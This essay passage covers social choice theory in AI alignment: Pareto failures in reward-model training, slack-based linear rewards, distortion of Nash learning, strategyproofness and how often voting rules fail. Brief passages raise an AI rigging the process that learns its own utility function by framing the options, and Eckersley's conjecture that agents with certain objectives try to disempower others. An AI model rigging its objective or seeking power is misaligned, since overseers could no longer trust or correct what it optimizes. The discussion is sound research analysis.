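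The same example violates *pairwise majority consistency*. This condition requires that if some linear reward agrees with the majority about every pair, the procedure must return the ranking that this reward gives. Two of the three annotators have the same ranking, and their own weights produce it, but training returns a different one. Ge and colleagues proved that both failures can occur under any loss function in a broad class of convex functions, which includes the ones developers normally use. (One set of weights in their proof doesn't produce the ranking they describe, but other weights do.)

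In the two examples here, the responses in the wrong order are close together, so the language model would lose little by producing the worse one. The theorem still matters because Pareto is a weak requirement that every standard voting rule satisfies. Hundreds of annotators will rarely all agree, but Hollender and Kraiczy also apply the result to training in which the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One response will often be better than another on all of them.

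### Richer rewards and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward function doesn't solve the problem if the function has a fixed size. For polynomials of any fixed degree, there are three annotators and a set of responses for which training violates both Pareto and pairwise majority consistency. The number of responses in the construction grows with the degree, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. A similar construction violates Pareto for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if their parameters have suitable bounds. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network used in language models.

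The other approach is to change the data. We can describe a comparison by the difference between the two responses' features, which has a direction and a length. Suppose these differences cover all directions equally and all have the same length, and at least two annotators weight the features in different proportions. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that training a linear reward then satisfies Pareto, even for pairs nobody has compared.

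The idea of the proof is geometric. With such even data, each annotator's part of the loss depends only on the size of the learned weights and the angle between them and the annotator's own weights, and it falls as the angle shrinks. If the learned weights went against a direction that everyone favors, turning them toward that direction by the right amount would shrink their angle with every annotator's weights. That would reduce the loss, so the original weights can't have minimized it.

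Pareto can fail when the differences have unequal lengths, but dividing each difference by its length fixes this. Covering all directions evenly is harder and might require reweighting the data or collecting more.

Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with this ideal data. If 51% of annotators have one set of weights and 49% have another, the condition requires the result to follow the 51% exactly, and to switch completely if the two groups swap sizes. Training gives a result between the two. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the condition is desirable here.

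### Enforcing agreement directly

Ge and colleagues looked for a linear reward that satisfies both conditions. They first changed the loss so that it counts only disagreements with the majority on each pair. This satisfies pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto, and they proved that no rule based only on majority verdicts can satisfy Pareto with linear rewards. When every linear reward goes against at least one majority, such a rule may override a unanimous preference, because majority verdicts don't distinguish it from one that 51% of people share.

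Their solution adapts the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat in majority votes. For first place, it considers the responses that some linear reward could rank first without contradicting any unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. It then fills second place in the same way, keeping first place fixed, and so on. The resulting ranking satisfies Pareto and pairwise majority consistency. It also puts a response first if most annotators do, and a response in first place stays there if it rises in an annotator's ranking.

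This rule can still be sensitive to clones. In the earlier example with a, b and c, each response beats one other response by majority. Adding a copy of c gives b a second win, and b then comes first if the features allow any ranking. The rule also assumes that every annotator's ranking comes from some linear reward. Otherwise, there may be no linear reward that respects all the unanimous preferences, and the rule can't even choose a first-place response.

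Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop this assumption and measure how far a linear reward falls short. They let each response's reward differ from the linear formula by an amount they call *slack*. Suppose responses a, b and c have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them only in that order or its reverse. We can get the ranking b, c, a by setting the weight to 1 and giving b a slack of 1.001, so the rewards are 0, 2.001 and 2.

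Their first method breaks any cycles among the majority preferences, then finds the weights that need the least total slack to respect the remaining majority preferences and all unanimous ones. Each preferred response must win by at least a margin η, and no weight can exceed 1 in absolute value. With *m* responses, the minimum total slack is at most η⌊*m*²/4⌋ (the brackets mean rounding down), and in some cases it is at least half of that. If the minimum is zero, a linear reward can satisfy all the constraints. A positive minimum may only mean that the margin is too large.

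Only responses in the data have slack, so developers would use only the linear part. But the weights that need the least slack can put more pairs in the wrong order than necessary. In one example with four responses, the first method's weights reverse four of the annotator's six preferences, while other weights reverse only two. A second method adds a penalty, with strength λ, for each pair in which the linear part misses the margin. Raising λ tends to reduce the errors and increase the slack, but the slack never exceeds (η + Δ√*d*)⌊*m*²/4⌋, where *d* is the number of features and Δ is the largest distance between two responses in the constraints.

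Nasipuri and colleagues tried both methods on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find statements they can agree on. They sampled 500 questions. For each, five people had ranked four statements, which makes 2,000 responses, and each response had 768 features. The table shows how often the linear part reversed a preference that the method was supposed to respect:

| Method | All preferences | Unanimous | Other majorities |
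|---|---|---|---|
| Least slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack with penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |

The total slack was about 0.002, although the bound for the first method allows up to 10. Both methods were faster than the Bradley–Terry fit, taking about 5 and 12 minutes compared with 50.

The comparison is a little unfair to Bradley–Terry training, which doesn't try to follow majorities. Some of its reversals of 3-to-2 votes may be reasonable compromises, but reversing a unanimous preference is harder to defend. The rates also cover only the preferences used to fit the weights, so they don't show how well the rewards would rank new statements, which is the main reason to want a linear reward.

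### Win rates don't determine welfare

Even a perfect fit to the comparisons can't recover how strongly people feel. Suppose annotators choose as Bradley and Terry assumed, each with their own rewards for responses a and b. Consider two populations:

| | Who | Reward of b minus reward of a | Chance of picking b |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population | Everyone | 0.41 | 60% |
| Second population | 80% of people | 1.10 | 75% |
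| | 20% of people | −6.91 | 0.1% |

In both populations, b wins 60% of comparisons. But on average, b's reward is 0.41 higher than a's in the first population and 0.50 lower in the second. A procedure that uses only the win rate must treat the populations alike, so it can't maximize total welfare in both, regardless of how it fits the rewards or how much data it has. Procaccia and colleagues use a similar pair of populations to show that every training method can be arbitrarily far from the average reward.

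The problem comes partly from pooling. If the same person compares a and b many times, we can use the Bradley–Terry model to work out the size of the gap from how often they pick b. Even two answers from each person would distinguish these populations. If each person's answers are independent, 36% of people would pick b twice in the first population and 45% in the second. Halpern and colleagues describe similar results, in which two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the different types of people under mild conditions.

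Reward modeling uses the randomness in people's choices as a common unit of utility. Someone who answers more consistently appears to care more, but may only be more careful. If annotators always pick the response they prefer, doubling an annotator's utilities doesn't change any answer. Reward modeling then passes the units test, because the data contain no information about strength of preference.

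### How much welfare can be lost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines *distortion* as the highest possible ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that a training method delivers. In the paper's model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and an annotator picks y over z with probability σ(β(*u*(y) − *u*(z))). The higher β is, the more reliably annotators choose what they prefer. When β is large, even a slight preference nearly always decides the choice, so the win rates reveal less about how strong the preferences are.

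Suppose β is 20. About 9% of people get a utility of 1 from response x and 0 from y, and the other 91% get 0 from x and 0.01 from y. The first group nearly always picks x. The second group picks y only 55% of the time, but it is so much larger that each response wins half the comparisons. If x had slightly fewer supporters, y would win, even though the average utility is about 0.09 for x and 0.009 for y. Average utility would then be lower by a factor of about 10, or β/2, than if x had won.

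Yang shows that some such loss is unavoidable and that training methods differ in how much they add. For large β, the results are:

| Method | Distortion |
|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per annotator | about β/2 |
| Nash learning | about β/2 |
| Bradley–Terry rewards, if the language model may change freely | at least about β, at most of order β² |
| Bradley–Terry rewards, if it must stay close to the original model | can grow exponentially with β or have no limit |

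*Nash learning* skips the reward model. It trains the language model to produce responses that people prefer at least half the time to those of any competing model, which in the simplest setting gives a maximal lottery. The last row matters most in practice, because developers normally penalize the model for moving away from the original. The distortion in that row is exponential or unlimited, depending on how they choose the pairs for comparison. Nash learning keeps its distortion bound of about β/2 under such a penalty, measured against the best model that stays equally close to the original.

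These bounds assume that everyone's utilities lie on the same scale from 0 to 1. They measure how much welfare a method loses on that scale, but don't help choose the scale. Nash learning also gives up the goal of a single utility function. It returns a model that produces responses, without scores to rank them by.

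## How much does a failed test count against a procedure?

Suppose someone wants the person in the running example to take job A, the grand job abroad, but a range-normalized sum favors B by 1.1 to 1. They can make A win without changing anyone's values, either by adding the bad job on another continent to the list or by recording the person's ambition under two names. If the procedure uses variance normalization, listing two extra copies of B also makes A win.

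Adding a bad option is an especially powerful way to change the ranking under range normalization. Suppose A scores higher than B on U by a share *a* of U's range, and B scores higher than A on V by a share *b* of V's range. A new option that scores far below the others on V but within the existing range on U multiplies V's range by some factor *t*, so B's advantage on V shrinks to *b*/*t*. A ranks above B once *t* exceeds *b*/*a*. An option that scores far below the others on U but within the existing range on V would help B instead. So whenever two inputs rank A and B differently, whoever writes the list of options can decide which ranks higher overall, unless something limits what may go on the list.

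The damage has a limit too. A sum with positive weights respects Pareto, so none of these tricks can put C above B.

The AI that builds a utility function from someone's values may also frame the problem, by proposing the policies, grouping the values and choosing which details of the world to distinguish. Armstrong's agenda describes a related conflict of interest, in which an AI asks the questions that determine a utility function and also tries to maximize that function. Such an AI could rig the learning process. Framing can also affect the result unintentionally, as when people give more weight to an objective because an analyst has split it into more parts.

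### Lying about preferences

A procedure that passes every framing test may still reward lying, because framing changes only how the problem is described, while a lie changes the reported preferences. For example, range normalization is unaffected by clones or the color of the star, but a participant can still gain by reporting that the other side's favorite is worthless.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem is nearly unavoidable for rules that name a single winner. A rule is *strategyproof* if no voter can ever get a better result by misreporting their ranking. When voters may submit any ranking and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which one voter's favorite among those options always wins.

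Lotteries help only a little. A *random dictatorship* gives each voter a fixed chance of being drawn to decide the outcome. No voter gains by lying, because a ballot counts only when its owner is drawn. Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with at least three options and strict rankings, random dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that are unanimous, meaning that an option everyone ranks first is certain to win. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) extends this result to rules whose lottery selects a set of options instead of a single one.

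Reporting utilities instead of rankings doesn't help either. Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that random dictatorships are still the only strategyproof and unanimous rules when voters report von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. *Strategy-Proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* gives a newer proof, and Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) later repaired one of its steps. *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) shows, without requiring unanimity, that a strategyproof rule that satisfies a continuity condition can use only the rankings contained in the utilities.

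Random dictatorship has a serious drawback. In the running example, it never picks the job worth 9 to both inputs, because that job is not the top option for either, even though it is worth more to both than an even gamble between A and B.

A weaker requirement is that honesty be each voter's best strategy on average, given what they believe about the others. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) shows that only dictatorships are both efficient and honest in this weaker sense. A rule is efficient here if no other rule would give everyone a higher expected utility before they learn their own preferences. Such a rule has to maximize a weighted sum of utilities, which gives voters a reason to exaggerate how strongly they feel.

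Random dictatorship also has trouble with ties. Suppose U is the dictator and is indifferent between two jobs, one of which V greatly prefers. A coin flip may pick the job V likes less, even though U would be just as happy with the other. There are better ways to break ties, but *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl 2015) shows that none of them makes random dictatorship both strategyproof and fully efficient for lotteries.

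Lying matters most when the inputs belong to different people. If they are all one person's values, only that person could misreport them. Framing matters in both cases, and protection against lies doesn't prevent it. If a procedure draws one value at random, for example, listing ambition twice gives it two chances of being drawn.

### Truthful training for language models

Hylland's theorem assumes that people may have any utility function. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a narrower setting in which more rules are strategyproof. A deployed AI answers many questions, choosing between two responses to each, and a person's utility is a weighted sum of the responses' features. The AI's effect on a person is then a sum with one term for each question.

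This structure permits *voting by issues*, where people vote separately on every question. They indicate which response they prefer but not by how much, so they can't exaggerate. Voting for the response they like less can only make it more likely. Majority voting on each question is therefore strategyproof, and so is following a randomly drawn person, which is called a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that a single model can match or closely approximate the average effect of a random dictatorship, because the model's own randomness replaces the random draw.

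If the training questions match those the AI will face, standard reward-model training produces a model with the same average effect as answering each question by picking an annotator at random and copying their choice. If annotators always pick what they prefer, the method is strategyproof. This is consistent with the earlier examples where training violates Pareto, because unanimity in this paper only covers cases where everyone has identical preferences, and a model with the right average effect can still give some wrong answers.

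Real training data are finite and noisy, which leaves more room for manipulation. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe Median-of-MLEs, an approximately strategyproof method that Kleine Buening and coauthors (2026) propose for such data. An MLE, or maximum-likelihood estimate, is the set of preference weights that best explains someone's choices. Taking the median helps because someone already above it can't raise it by exaggerating further.

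A truthful procedure can still produce far less welfare than the best choice would. Suppose response x is worth 1 to each of nine people and nothing to a tenth, while y is worth 100 to the tenth and nothing to the others. A random dictator picks x 90% of the time, for an expected total of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 100 = 18.1. Always picking y would give 100, and a coin flip would give 54.5. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the ratio of the best total to the random dictator's has no upper limit.

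They then looked for such cases in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. In all four, the random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare. In the kidney and food data, people mostly disagreed about how much things mattered rather than which way to choose. But in the language-model data from 2,387 annotators, some people ended up worse off than under random responses, whether the model maximized total welfare, used standard training or imitated a random dictator. Setting a floor on everyone's welfare prevents this but lowers average welfare.

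These results take the questions and the annotators as given. A developer who chooses which annotators to recruit has already chosen how different values are weighted, even if every annotator is honest.

### How often do rules fail?

A test fails if there is a single bad profile, so a failure might be too rare to worry about. Dougherty and Heckelman (2020), in *The probability of violating Arrow's conditions*, estimated how often voting rules violate Arrow's conditions with three options. Pandit and Cutrone (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems*, extended the work to six options and up to 10,000 voters. They tested 13 rules, generating 10,000 random profiles for each setting. The figures here are for 10,000 voters, and every possible count of how many voters hold each ranking is equally likely:

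| Options | Borda violates IIA | Ranked Pairs violates IIA | Majority rule violates transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.1% | 75.9% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 24.1% |

With five or more options, every rule except majority rule violated IIA on nearly every profile. Pandit and Cutrone found more violations than Dougherty and Heckelman because they used a more sensitive search.

Pareto failures were much rarer. With at least ten voters, every rule violated Pareto in under 1% of profiles. But with three voters and six options, counting first places violated it in 63% of profiles, because that rule treats all options with no first places as tied, even if everybody prefers one of them to another. A person choosing among many options with a few conflicting values is closer to this case than to a national election.

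The IIA figures look worse than they are. A profile counts as a violation if some rearrangement of the other options would change how two options compare, so the percentages don't measure how often anything goes wrong, or how badly. Sana and colleagues instead measure the size of the change. They remove each option in turn, apply the rule again, and count how many swaps of neighbors separate the new ranking from the old one. With *m* options, the score is

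σ = 1 − (total swaps) / (*m* × (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/2),

so 1 means that removals never matter and 0 means that each one reverses the ranking of the rest. A second score measures respect for majorities. If M is the smallest share of voters who agree with the result about any pair, the score is M/(1 − M) when M is below one half, and 1 otherwise.

In the earlier election, 45% of voters rank x, z, y and 55% rank y, x, z, so the Borda order is x, y, z. Removing z swaps x and y, but removing x or y leaves the order of the other two unchanged, so the first score is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. Only 45% of voters rank x above y, so the second score is 0.45/0.55 = 0.82.

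Sana and colleagues applied five rules to 1,070 Scottish local elections. They report these scores for a five-candidate contest in Renfrewshire in 2022:

| Rule | Stability when a candidate leaves | Respect for majorities |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| One point for each of a voter's top two | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| One point for each of a voter's top three | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| First places only | 0.80 | 0.44 |
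| Single transferable vote | 0.73 | 0.44 |

A Borda score of 0.93 means the five removals together caused 2 swaps out of a possible 30. The Borda rule also scored highest more often than any other rule across the whole dataset. A rule that almost always fails the yes-or-no test can therefore be quite stable in practice.

Real preferences also produce fewer majority cycles than random ones. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used survey ratings of parties and candidates to reconstruct voters' rankings in 253 elections across 59 countries. They found one election without a majority winner, Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it did have one once they corrected for under-represented voters.

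### When does a rare failure matter?

The election results may not carry over to an AI's choices, because an AI has far more options than a ballot has candidates, and those options may not fall on a left-right scale as parties roughly do. Barbaro and Kurella note that cycles become more likely in simulations as the number of options grows and preferences become more random. The studies also tested voting rules against Arrow's conditions, so they provide little evidence about how often clones or finer descriptions would change a sum of normalized utilities.

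Average failure rates can also understate the risk when someone is looking for failures. Someone who wants A to win will search for a list of options that makes it win instead of drawing one at random. Low measured rates are therefore more reassuring when the options come from a source with no stake in the result.

Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, argues that whether rarity excuses a failure depends on what the rule is for. A worry that a voting rule will produce chaos should shrink as chaos becomes less likely. But some people claim that an election is legitimate only if its winner expresses the will of the people. Ingham asks us to imagine honest candidates, fair institutions and well-informed voters whose majority preferences form a cycle. If the people's will is what a majority prefers, no winner could be legitimate, which seems absurd. The case counts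 against this claim even if it never occurs, just as an unlikely trolley problem can count against a moral theory.

A value-synthesis procedure used to approximate what someone wants can fail in rare cases and still be the best tool available. But if its result is supposed to *define* what the person wants, an absurd result in a rare case is evidence that the definition is wrong. Armstrong's position is in between, since he says that he is constructing the utility function and asks only that it be adequate. But a powerful agent that maximizes the result may seek out situations that are rare today, so even an adequate approximation needs to work well in them.

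### Does elegance sacrifice real preferences?

Armstrong warns that searching for an elegant utility function could be dangerous if the search loses genuine human preferences. For example, he considers treating preferences about one's own identity differently because they seem more fragile than others. The agent could combine them with a smooth minimum, which responds most to whichever preference is least satisfied. This method violates Pareto for lotteries, so a designer who insisted on Harsanyi's conditions would have to reject it, even if it matched how the person wants to live.

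Armstrong's warning is a good reason to be careful with conditions that fix the form of the answer. It is a weaker objection to invariance tests, which rule out only responses to changes that aren't supposed to matter. If a change does matter to the person, as it matters to a polite guest whether an apple is the last one, the tester has picked the wrong change and should drop that test. The warning applies more directly to the demand for a single utility function, since human preferences don't naturally have that form.

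### Uncertain objectives

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues against that demand. He starts from theorems in population ethics, where several plausible principles each require one population to be at least as good as another. Together these requirements form a cycle, so no complete ranking can satisfy them all. Learning the ranking from human feedback doesn't help, because people who hold the conflicting principles will give conflicting answers. Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should have uncertain objectives.

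One version leaves some comparisons open, and it must leave at least two open in any such cycle. It can't leave only the comparison of z with x open, because a ranking that puts x above y and y above z must also put x above z. Another version assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the *n* requirements in a cycle, so the *n* probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 1/*n* or more. In Condorcet's paradox, choosing one of the three voters' rankings at random achieves this minimum, since it goes against each majority exactly one third of the time.

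Eckersley sets Arrow's theorem aside because its assumptions may not apply to AI. He is right that an AI might be able to compare people's utilities. But he also says the theorem depends on a need to prevent lying, which is an assumption of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, not Arrow's.

Eckersley's argument for uncertain objectives challenges the single utility function, but the tests still apply to whatever replaces it. A procedure that ranks one option above another only when every input does, and otherwise leaves them unranked, passes all the tests for names, units, clones, duplicated values and finer descriptions. But it leaves A and B unranked, so the agent needs another way to choose between them. Eckersley's suggestions include asking a human, doing nothing and choosing at random. These methods can fail the same tests. If the agent picks at random from the unbeaten options, adding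 a copy of A raises the chance of job A from one half to two thirds.

He also conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that uncertain agents mostly won't. If true, this would be a much stronger reason to give up a single utility function, but he doesn't prove it.

### Are preferences the right inputs?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to the inputs as well as the output. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and sometimes have no preference between options that serve very different values. Rationality does not require them to form one. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow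 standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate these standards.

If they are right, a procedure that fills in every missing comparison misrepresents the person, even if it passes every test. But developers would still have to combine different people's judgments about what a good assistant does, and listing one annotator twice or adding rewordings of a response could distort the combined result too.

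Some proposals seem to violate anonymity, such as giving more say about harmful content to the people it harms most. They need not violate it if the test moves each person's stake along with their judgment, so that swapping two people's names should change nothing. Credences in moral theories should likewise move with the theories when their names are swapped.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also distinguish the rule a system uses from the standard we use to judge its results. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that writes out copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up their answers may measure enjoyment well but still be a bad way to decide what the model should do. No invariance test would reveal the mistake, because the people who wrote the stories aren't in the profile.
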